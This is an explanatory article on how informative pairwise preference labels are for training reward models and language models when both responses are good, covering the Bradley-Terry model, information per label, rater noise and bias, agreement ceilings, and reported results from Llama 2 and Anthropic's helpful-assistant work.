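# How informative pairwise preferences remain when both responses are of high quality

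## How comparisons are used to train language models

A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The rater who makes the judgement can be a person or another language model, called an AI judge. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgements or more and use them to train language models to produce more responses of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

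*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training (the training after a model's initial training on web text) into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences cover questions where no answer is simply correct, such as which explanation is clearer or which poem is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that people can often reliably pick the better answer long before they could write it themselves.

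When language models were first trained on comparisons, one of the two responses was often visibly poor. Current models fail less visibly on ordinary requests, and raters find it harder to choose between two good answers. How much a model can still learn from that choice depends on how training uses it.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

For example, a prompt might ask, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The language model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible response, and the developers sample two responses from it. One recommends six minutes and a rinse in cold water, and the other recommends twenty minutes. A rater reads both and picks the first. The developers store the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. "Preferred" means only better than the alternative shown. Lambert stresses that both responses may be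 correct, or both wrong.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this step in detail for an early Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the models. At each turn they chose one of two responses to continue with and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest marking and treated the rest as equal, so training used only which response was preferred, not how strongly.

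The developers then train a reward model on the stored choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a response to a prompt. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. Developers build a reward model because it can score any response to any prompt, while the raters judged only a limited set of pairs.

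The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. The cycle can then start again with comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Bai and colleagues repeated it roughly every week. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors supplied the human data. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts.

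*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on stored pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model. Training adjusts the policy so that the preferred response in each pair outscores the rejected one.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

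Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality of A − quality of B)))

Suppose the quality gap, the true difference in quality between the two responses, is 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so raters pick the better response about 73% of the time. They split evenly when the gap is 0 and pick the better response about 95% of the time when it is 3. These percentages are all that define the scale, so a gap of 1 means only that raters pick the better response 73% of the time. The level of quality cancels out, so adding ten points to both responses doesn't change the percentages.

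A reward model scores both responses, and the difference between the scores, called the margin, estimates the quality gap. To train the model, developers put the margin into the formula to get the probability of the rater's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they picked the other. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

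*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true quality, which each rater perceives with some error. The difference between a rater's errors on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The paper also points out that in reward modelling a given response typically appears in only one comparison. On a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots with 1.7 million comparisons, by contrast, each chatbot appears in thousands of comparisons, and its strength can be estimated from those results. A reward model has to estimate a response's quality from features the response shares with others, so each score depends on choices that raters made about different text.

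Lambert lists several reasons to doubt the assumptions: preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula can still fit well. When Bai and colleagues checked a reward model they had trained only on helpfulness comparisons, raters preferred the higher-scoring response at rates close to those the formula predicts.

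### Agreement rate and reward-model accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs. The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. These figures come from different pairs and different people, so they can't be used to rank the raters. Agreement is also lower than the formula might suggest. At a gap of 1, each rater picks the better response with probability 0.73, but two independent raters agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

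Reward-model accuracy, as defined in the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The preferred response is the one the rater chose, even if the rater made a mistake. On pairs with a gap of 1, a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would reach only about 73% accuracy, because the rater chose the worse response in the remaining pairs. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on pairs not used in its training, and also checking its calibration and the behaviour of the resulting system.

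### Good responses and close responses

Two responses can both be good without being close in quality, as the egg prompt shows. The quality values below are invented.

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Quality of A and B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and close | Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water. | Boil for six minutes, then cool it under the tap. | 5.1 and 5.0 | 52% |
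| Good and far apart | The same advice, with timings for runnier and firmer yolks and for larger eggs. | Boil for six minutes, then cool it under the tap. | 7.0 and 5.0 | 88% |
| Bad and close | Boil for twenty minutes. | Boil for twenty-two minutes. | 1.0 and 0.9 | 52% |
| Bad and far apart | Boil for twenty minutes. | Microwave it in its shell for six minutes. | 1.0 and −1.0 | 88% |

Twenty minutes is a useless answer because it gives a hard yolk, but microwaving the egg is much worse because it can explode. A rater can rank these two answers with some confidence, although neither helps. The rater would struggle to rank twenty minutes against twenty-two, for the same reason as with the two good answers in the first row.

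Close pairs are common in ordinary training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular preference datasets, of about 61,000 and 7,000 pairs, in which language models had rated the responses. In about half the pairs in each dataset, the two ratings differed by less than one point.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. This may not be true of real raters and reward models. Bai and colleagues gave three possible reasons why their reward models did worse on pairs in which both responses scored highly: such pairs have similar scores, the training data contain few very good responses, and telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability. The first reason concerns the gap, but the other two would make good pairs harder to compare even at the same gap.

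### Why one strong model tends to produce both

Developers usually draw both responses from the policy in training or from closely related models. Lambert's explanation is that models differ in their writing habits, and preferences about a related model's responses carry over better to the policy.

If the model is strong, both samples will usually be good, but how close they are in quality depends on how much the model's responses vary. If the quality of its responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gap between two samples is about 1.13 × s. This gap does not depend on the mean, so raising the model's average quality does not by itself bring the samples closer together.

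The spread among a model's responses also tends to shrink as the model improves. This is probably partly because failures disappear. A weak model may give a good answer on one draw and a bad one on the next, while a strong model gives some version of the good answer nearly every time. Preference training also narrows the range of responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the best policy for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales, so the odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(margin/β), where the margin is the difference in their scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, and the reward model has learned this exactly. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and a policy that started out using the two words equally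 often ends up using the preferred one 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses synonyms to make the same point about both RLHF and DPO. Bai and colleagues were concerned about this narrowing and collected comparisons from several versions of their policy at once to offset it.

Measurements of similarity give qualified support to the same conclusion. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured their similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. Even among same-prompt pairs that expressed different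 ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

Similarity of text is only a rough guide to similarity in quality. "Boil the egg for six minutes" and "boil the egg for sixteen minutes" are almost the same text, but the second instruction overcooks the egg. Two responses from a strong model can also differ widely in quality, for instance on a mathematics problem that the model solves half the time. They tend to be closest in quality on requests that the model already handles well.

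### Informative about what?

Suppose a rater compares the two egg answers, which are both good and close in quality, and picks the first. How much we learn from that choice depends on what we wanted to find out.

When the gap between two responses is 0.1, the label identifies the better one about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. For some purposes, though, only the order matters. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to select the best of several responses only needs to rank them correctly, because any scores that preserve the true order will select the same winner.

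People training a model may want to know how large the gap in score is between two responses. A single choice looks the same whether the gap is 0.1 or 3. The size can be estimated only from how often the higher-scoring response is chosen across many raters or many similar pairs, which is about 52 times out of 100 for a gap of 0.1 and 95 for a gap of 3. A near-even split among a hundred raters is therefore good evidence that the gap is small, even though it is poor evidence about which response is better. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap, because the score serves as the reward and the difference in score determines how far training shifts the odds between the two responses.

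How a comparison should change the policy depends on which response is better and by how much, but also on how probable the policy already makes each response, the training method, and which responses the rater never saw. DPO, for example, pushes the rejected response down relative to the preferred one even when both are good. And a correct label on two good answers carries little information about a better third answer that the rater wasn't shown.

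## How much one comparison tells as the quality gap shrinks

When two responses are close in quality, raters pick the better one only slightly more often than chance, so one label gives very little information about which response is better. It still gives nearly as much information about the size of the quality gap as a single label can. Both results follow from the Bradley-Terry model, and both can fail if raters share a bias or can't see small differences.

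### Which response is better

Suppose a developer knows that two responses differ by a gap of 2 but has no idea which is better. The missing information amounts to one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A rater then picks response A. Raters pick the better response 88% of the time at this gap, so the developer can now be 88% sure that A is better. If p is the probability that a rater picks the better response, the uncertainty that remains after one label, in bits, is

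H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to 0 when p is 100%. At 88%, H is 0.53 bits, so the label provides the other 0.47. By the same calculation, the label provides 0.16 bits at a quality gap of 1, 0.044 at a gap of 0.5, and 0.002 at a gap of 0.1.

When the gap is small, the share of raters who pick the better response exceeds 50% by about a quarter of the gap, because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its centre. The information in one label is then about 0.18 × gap², so halving the gap reduces the information to about a quarter.

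The number of labels needed grows in the same way. Suppose many raters judge the same pair independently, and the developer wants to establish that A is better. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of declaring A better when the two are really tied, and requires an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage when it exists. With n labels, the share favouring A has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To meet both requirements, A's expected lead over 50% must be about 2.5 standard errors. The lead is about gap/4, which gives

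n ≈ 25 / gap²

The approximation gives 100 labels at a gap of 0.5 and 2,500 at a gap of 0.1. It is too rough at a gap of 2, where the exact percentages give about 8 labels.

Other tests need different numbers of labels but follow the same rule. If a tie is impossible and a majority vote only has to be right 95% of the time, about 1,100 labels are enough at a gap of 0.1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that any method needs at least 324 labels to tell a gap of 0.1 in A's favour from the same gap in B's favour with at most 5% errors.

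Choosing comparisons more cleverly does not remove the inverse-square rule either. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) studies algorithms that rank many items and use earlier results to choose each comparison. Such an algorithm could compare two close items indirectly, by comparing each with a third. The number of comparisons still grows at least as fast as one over the square of each item's lead over its nearest neighbour, where the lead is how far the probability of winning is from one half. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the algorithm is designed to use that fact.

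Ren and colleagues assume each item has its own separate score. A reward model relies on features that items share, so it can do better on an individual pair. For example, it can learn from thousands of other pairs that correct timings matter, then correctly order two egg recipes of similar quality that no one has compared.

### How large the gap is

Fisher information measures how precisely labels let us estimate an unknown number, here the size of the quality gap. If each label provides Fisher information I, an estimate from n labels has a standard error of about 1/√(n × I).

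Two quantities determine I. One is the slope, meaning how fast the share of raters who prefer A changes as the gap changes. The other is the variance of a single label, counted as 1 if the rater picks A and 0 otherwise. Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the variance. In the Bradley-Terry model the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so

I = p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that one comparison gives about the quality gap is largest at a tie, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the share of raters who pick the better response from 50% to 62%, an easy change to detect. Widening it from 3 to 3.5 raises the share only from 95% to 97%.

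A developer training a reward model wants to estimate the weights that turn features into scores. According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), the Fisher information a comparison provides about them is p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features. Comparing two nearly identical responses therefore provides almost no information about the weights, even though raters split evenly between them. An even split between a long, detailed answer and a short, direct one is much more informative, because it shows that raters value the extra detail about as much as the brevity.

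### Why both results are true

The table shows what happens when 100 raters judge a pair. The last column gives a typical 95% confidence interval for the gap.

| Quality gap | Raters who pick the better response | Bits per label about which is better | Labels needed to establish which is better | Fisher information about the size | Interval after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | 2,500 | 0.249 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
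| 0.5 | 62% | 0.044 | 100 | 0.235 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 27 | 0.197 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 8 | 0.105 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 5 | 0.045 | 2.1 to 3.9 |

The closest pair has the narrowest interval, but it includes zero, so either response could be the better one. The interval for the widest gap is more than twice as broad but excludes zero, so the order is clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) bases a method for choosing pairs on this distinction between an interval's width and its position. Once the whole interval lies on one side of zero, further labels on that pair are unnecessary if only the order matters.

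The choice of target also explains why two theoretical papers give opposite advice. Sun and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error in a reward model's estimated gaps. The limit has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it grows when raters are nearly unanimous, and they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, instead count how many pairs the model orders correctly, and recommend large gaps. They argue that the model orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. An error of 0.3 can reverse the order when the gap is 0.1, but not when it is 2.

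Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They trained one network on the original scores and another on scores that kept the same order but were evenly spaced, which widened the smallest gaps. When data were scarce, the second network ordered more pairs correctly, and its advantage was greatest on the closest pairs. This advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

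### Sensitivity and random answers

Raters differ in how well they perceive quality. The usual way to model this is to multiply the gap by a number k, the rater's sensitivity:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × gap))

A rater with k = 0 guesses, and a rater with a very large k almost always picks the better response. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses this formula for a group of raters whose sensitivities the developer already knows.

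The probability p that a rater prefers one response depends only on the quality gap multiplied by k, the rater's sensitivity, so the number of labels needed becomes about 25/(k × gap)². Halving k quadruples this number; at a gap of 0.5, it rises from 100 to 400 when k falls from 1 to 0.5. The Fisher information about the gap becomes k² × p(1 − p), so halving k cuts it to a quarter when the responses are equally good. If all raters have the same sensitivity on all pairs, k can be set to 1 by changing the units of quality. Sensitivity matters when it differs between raters, or when the same raters find some pairs harder to judge.

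More sensitive raters can make up for responses that vary less in quality. Sun and colleagues calculated how often raters pick the better of two responses when the quality of a model's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The result depends only on k × s, where k is the raters' sensitivity. Raters are right 67.5% of the time when k × s is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2. If a policy's responses become half as varied in quality, raters need twice the sensitivity to stay as accurate.

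Raters also make mistakes unrelated to the gap, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a rater answers a share r of pairs at random and follows the Bradley-Terry formula on the rest. The margin by which the better response's win rate exceeds 50% is then multiplied by 1 − r at every gap. If r is 20%, a label at a gap of 2 carries 0.29 bits instead of 0.47, and close pairs need about 1.6 times as many labels.

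On close pairs, a rater who answers half the pairs at random is hard to distinguish from one with half the normal sensitivity, because learning from either takes about four times as many labels as usual. They differ on easy pairs. At a gap of 8, the less sensitive rater picks the better response 98% of the time, while the one who answers half at random never exceeds 75%. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, similarly compares labels from simulated raters who err mainly on close pairs with labels flipped at random. Random flips also produce wrong labels on obvious pairs, and no reward function can explain those errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, lets researchers combine both kinds of error in one simulated rater.

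Reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping labels in several preference datasets barely changed reward-model performance until 30% to 40% were flipped. Flipping 30% cuts the better response's lead to 40% of its original size, which multiplies the labels needed by about six, so these datasets probably had more labels than necessary. The flips fell on easy and hard pairs alike and favoured no particular kind of response, so the experiment is weak evidence that reward models can tolerate errors that consistently favour one kind.

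### A threshold below which raters guess

In the Bradley-Terry model, even a tiny quality gap shifts raters' choices slightly, so enough votes will reveal the gap. Real raters may instead have a discrimination threshold, the smallest gap they can detect. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple version in which comparisons are always correct above the threshold and unpredictable below it.

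If unpredictable means a coin flip, p is exactly 50% at every gap below the threshold. Each label then carries zero bits about which response is better, so collecting more labels does not help. The Fisher information about the gap's size is also zero, because the slope is zero. Raters split evenly whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.1, and an even split shows only that the gap is below the threshold. The result that close pairs are the most informative about size therefore does not hold for these raters. The assumption that Ajtai and colleagues make also allows raters to do worse than a coin flip, since they could all pick the inferior response every time.

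Perception researchers often use a softer definition. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) defines a just-noticeable difference as one that 75% of observers can see. Detection improves smoothly as differences grow, so observers still have some ability to see smaller ones. If 75% of raters pick the better response, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 1.1. The guide also distinguishes seeing a difference from judging quality. Anyone can see that a blurred photograph differs from a grainy one, but the two may be equally good. Similarly, raters can notice that two answers are organised differently without knowing which is organised better.

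It is hard to show that a threshold exists. Distinguishing a rater who is right 52% of the time from one who is guessing takes about 2,500 labels, and most preference datasets have only one or a few per pair. Thresholds probably also vary from person to person. If only a fifth of raters can detect a gap, the group's votes will still lean towards the better response, but the other four-fifths of raters will in effect be answering at random.

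### Bias that outweighs quality

Random errors slow learning down, but the majority still ends up on the right side if there are enough votes. Bias can put the majority on the wrong side. To model it, add a term b for any pull towards A that has nothing to do with quality:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k × gap + b)))

Suppose A is better by 0.5, k is 1, and B is longer. Raters like length, which gives B an advantage of 0.8, so b is −0.8. The sum is −0.3, so each rater picks A only 43% of the time and is wrong the other 57%. The majority of 101 raters is wrong about 93% of the time, so collecting more votes makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

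Most raters choose the worse response when their bias towards it exceeds k × gap, so a fixed bias does more damage as the quality gap shrinks. With a bias of 0.8 towards the longer response, 77% of raters choose the shorter response, A, when it is better by 2, but only 33% do when it is better by 0.1. Lower sensitivity has the same effect, because raters who barely perceive quality choose mostly by length.

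Xing points out that a reward model can fit such votes perfectly. If each response gets a fixed bonus for its length or format, the scores that fit the votes are quality plus that bonus. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the scores measure quality. Bai and colleagues found that raters preferred higher-scoring responses about as often as the formula predicted, but a model that had learned the raters' preference for length would also pass this check.

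### The noise floor

Even a reward model that orders every pair correctly will mismatch some raters' choices. This error is the noise floor, and the agreement rate gives an estimate of it.

Assume that every rater picks the better response with the same probability q on every pair, and that raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = q² + (1 − q)²

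Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 71% gives a q of about 82%. A perfect predictor would match a single rater on 82% of pairs, so the noise floor is 18%.

The perfect predictor agrees with raters more often than they agree with one another because it adds no errors of its own. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same effect in simulations of two noisy raters sorting items into two classes. Agreement was measured with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on 1,000 of the raters' labels scored 0.67 against the raters, who scored 0.58 against each other. The advantage can disappear if the model lacks information that the raters used.

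*TripScore* (2025) applies the calculation to travel plans, using a version for three possible answers. Annotators agreed with one another 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A model that matched annotators on 60.3% of cases would then be right on about 69%. As a check, *TripScore* compares the predicted rate at which all three annotators agree with the observed rate of 59.0% and finds a close match. With only two possible answers, this check would provide no evidence, because among any three votes either all agree or exactly one pair does, so the pairwise agreement rate determines the three-way rate regardless of how the raters behave. A useful check in that case needs at least four raters per comparison.

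The 82% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 42% of pairs are so easy that every rater gets them right, and that raters choose at random on the other 58%. Raters still agree on 71% of pairs (42% plus half of 58%), but a perfect predictor now matches a rater on only 71% of pairs, not 82%. If errors are independent and no pair misleads raters on average, the true match rate must lie between 71% and 82%. For responses from a strong model, a mixture of obvious and nearly tied pairs is more realistic than equal difficulty, so 82% is probably too high.

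The mixture also affects how much extra raters help. If every rater is right 82% of the time on every pair, the majority of five is right about 96% of the time. If the errors instead come from raters guessing at random on 58% of pairs, the majority of five is still right only 71% of the time.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. If all raters pick the longer response every time, they agree on 100% of pairs, and the formula gives a q of 100% even if the longer response is often worse. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on accuracy that allows for correlated raters. Two raters who are both right must agree, so the agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one rater being right never makes the other less likely to be right, that probability is at least q². Average accuracy is therefore at most the square root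 of the agreement rate, or 84% for an agreement rate of 71%. Raters with a strong shared bias can be far below this limit, and a reward model that has learned the bias could agree with them more often than a perfect judge of quality would.

Some datasets measure a ceiling directly. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of graphic-design preferences with five raters per pair, takes as its ceiling the average share of raters who side with the majority, which is 74.1%. That is only about five points above the 69% that five people flipping coins would average, because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority.

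### When no set of scores fits the choices

All these calculations assume that each response has a fixed quality and that raters' choices depend on the difference in quality. Pukdee and colleagues asked what training recovers without that assumption. They start from the probability that raters prefer one response to the other, for each prompt and each pair of responses. Comparison data can reveal only these probabilities, even with unlimited labels.

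The Bradley-Terry model can't fit every set of preference probabilities. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score gap in each pair is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. If the actual figure is 60%, no scores can reproduce all three percentages.

Pukdee and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if a developer always draws the preferred response from one source, such as a strong model, and independently draws the rejected response from another, such as a weak model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the other. This score measures quality only to the extent that quality is what distinguishes the sources.

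Training produces scores even when no set of scores can match the raters' preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The closest fit can still rank the responses in the wrong order, even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best response, B is second and C is last. About 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. The Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by total wins when all pairs have the same number of votes, so it puts B first.

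Doubling the number of votes on A against B would return A to first place, even though no rater's preferences had changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general result that if the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, the learned scores depend on which responses developers sampled for comparison.

Xing looked for this kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Inconsistencies of the A-B-C kind made up 4.2% of the variation in the chatbots' results against one another, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. After a correction for chance, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly equivalent to an error of 0.08 in each gap. An error of that size is negligible for most pairs but would matter at a gap of 0.1. Xing proposes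 that raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but the votes also pool many people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern.

Differences in attention can hide a large quality gap even when the scores fit. Suppose two programs look equally good, but one has a serious security flaw that raters rarely notice. The true gap might be 5 and the raters' sensitivity on this pair only 0.02, which gives a product of 0.1. About 52% of raters would then pick the safe program, the same share as if the programs were almost equally good and the raters fully attentive. Xing proved that choices alone cannot separate these explanations, no matter how many labels developers collect or how large the reward model is. An even split is therefore good evidence of a small gap only if raters were able to see the difference. Developers can check this by changing the conditions, for example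 by giving raters more time or a tool that tests the code. If 90% of raters then choose the safe program, the gap was large and raters had missed it.

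## What happened to labels and reward models as responses improved

Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 both kept collecting comparisons as the model producing the responses improved. Meta's raters increasingly reported that they could barely tell the two responses apart. Anthropic's reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately when the responses were better. A shrinking difference in quality between the paired responses would explain both results, but other things changed during both projects. Both companies' models were far weaker than current ones.

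### Meta's raters became less certain

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2. Raters wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 to about 249,000 comparisons. As it trained better chat models, it used them to produce the responses for later comparisons.

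Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. The paper plots these shares but doesn't give percentages. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to the model's improvement, which left raters choosing between two equally good responses.

That is probably part of the explanation, but Meta also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Harder prompts could push the ratings either way. A model that fails on some attempts produces pairs with a large gap in quality, which are easier to judge. But answers to hard questions are also harder to check, so raters may be unsure even when one response is much better. The average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), so raters had more to read, and new raters joined who may have used the four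 markings differently. A cleaner test would have the same raters judge responses from the first and last models to the same prompts.

### Accuracy at each rating

Meta's final reward model for helpfulness gave the higher score to the rater's choice in 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better". The figure was 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better / unsure". For Meta's separate safety reward model, the figure on safety comparisons fell from 94.3% to 55.3% across the same four ratings.

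An accuracy of 54.7% is close to chance, but the reward model may not be at fault. Raters who say they are unsure are probably close to guessing, and models can't predict guesses. Touvron and colleagues also report that raters agreed with one another more often when the two responses were distinct than when they were similar.

The reward model's average accuracy on helpfulness was 63.2%. Equal numbers of pairs at each rating would have given about 66%, so the test set had more pairs whose responses were rated close in quality. Because the average depends on this mix, it can fall without the reward model getting any worse. If 20% of all pairs moved from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure" and accuracy at each rating stayed the same, average accuracy would drop by about five points.

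The later labels were still useful. Reward model accuracy kept rising as Meta added batches, and Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. But the batches also got much larger, so we can't tell from this how much a single late label improved accuracy compared with an early one.

### Using the strength of a preference

Meta also tried to make use of the four markings in training. The usual loss depends only on the score margin, here the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Meta subtracted a number m from the margin, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

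loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(score margin − m))))

In the large version, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker markings. In the small version, it was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose the preferred response in a "significantly better" pair outscores the other by 1. The usual loss is 0.31, but with an m of 3 it is 2.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The table gives the resulting accuracy on helpfulness comparisons.

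| Rater's marking | Without m | Small m | Large m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large m gave the best results on distinct pairs and the worst on the closest ones, but all the effects are below two points. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch for testing, so each marking has at most a few thousand test comparisons, and the differences on the closest pairs could be chance.

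Subtracting m also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. The differences between scores then exaggerate the quality gap and no longer give the right percentages in the Bradley-Terry formula. Meta accepted these drawbacks because it considered accuracy on distinct pairs the most important for improving the chat model. That judgement is less safe once nearly all of the policy's responses are good.

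### Anthropic's reward models did worse on better responses

Bai and colleagues divided their helpfulness comparisons into three sets. The first had 44,000 comparisons of responses from an early model. The second had 52,000 comparisons of responses that a reward model had chosen as the best of several samples, usually 16. The third had 22,000 comparisons of responses from models trained with reinforcement learning. The final reward model was 74% accurate on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

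If the reward model ordered every pair correctly and all pairs within a set were equally hard, a label would carry 0.17 bits about which response is better in the first set and 0.09 in the third, about half as much. The true fall may have been larger, because Anthropic had already discarded the comparisons marked with the weakest preference, and these may have become more common. The raters also changed. Bai and colleagues thought that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, but that experienced ones may have drifted towards more unusual conversations.

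In a second test, the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Their three explanations, mentioned earlier, may all be true at once.

Selecting only pairs in which both responses score above a threshold narrows the gap between their scores. If scores are independent and normally distributed, two responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but by only 0.66 when both come from the top half. Accuracy would therefore fall even if good responses were no harder to judge than bad ones.

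**Few excellent examples.** The early models rarely produced excellent responses, so the reward model had seen few comparisons between them.

Comparing two good responses takes finer judgement. Noticing that an answer ignores the question is easier than noticing that one of two sound arguments rests on weaker evidence.

The method may also have contributed, because it applied the threshold to the reward model's own scores. Some responses have high scores because the reward model overrates them, and these would tend to make up a larger share of the responses kept at a higher threshold.

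### Separating the explanations

The remedy depends on the explanation. More comparisons of excellent responses would help if examples are scarce, and better raters or more capable reward models would help if the comparisons require finer judgement. If the gaps between responses are small, neither remedy may be worth much, because the worse response is almost as good as the better one.

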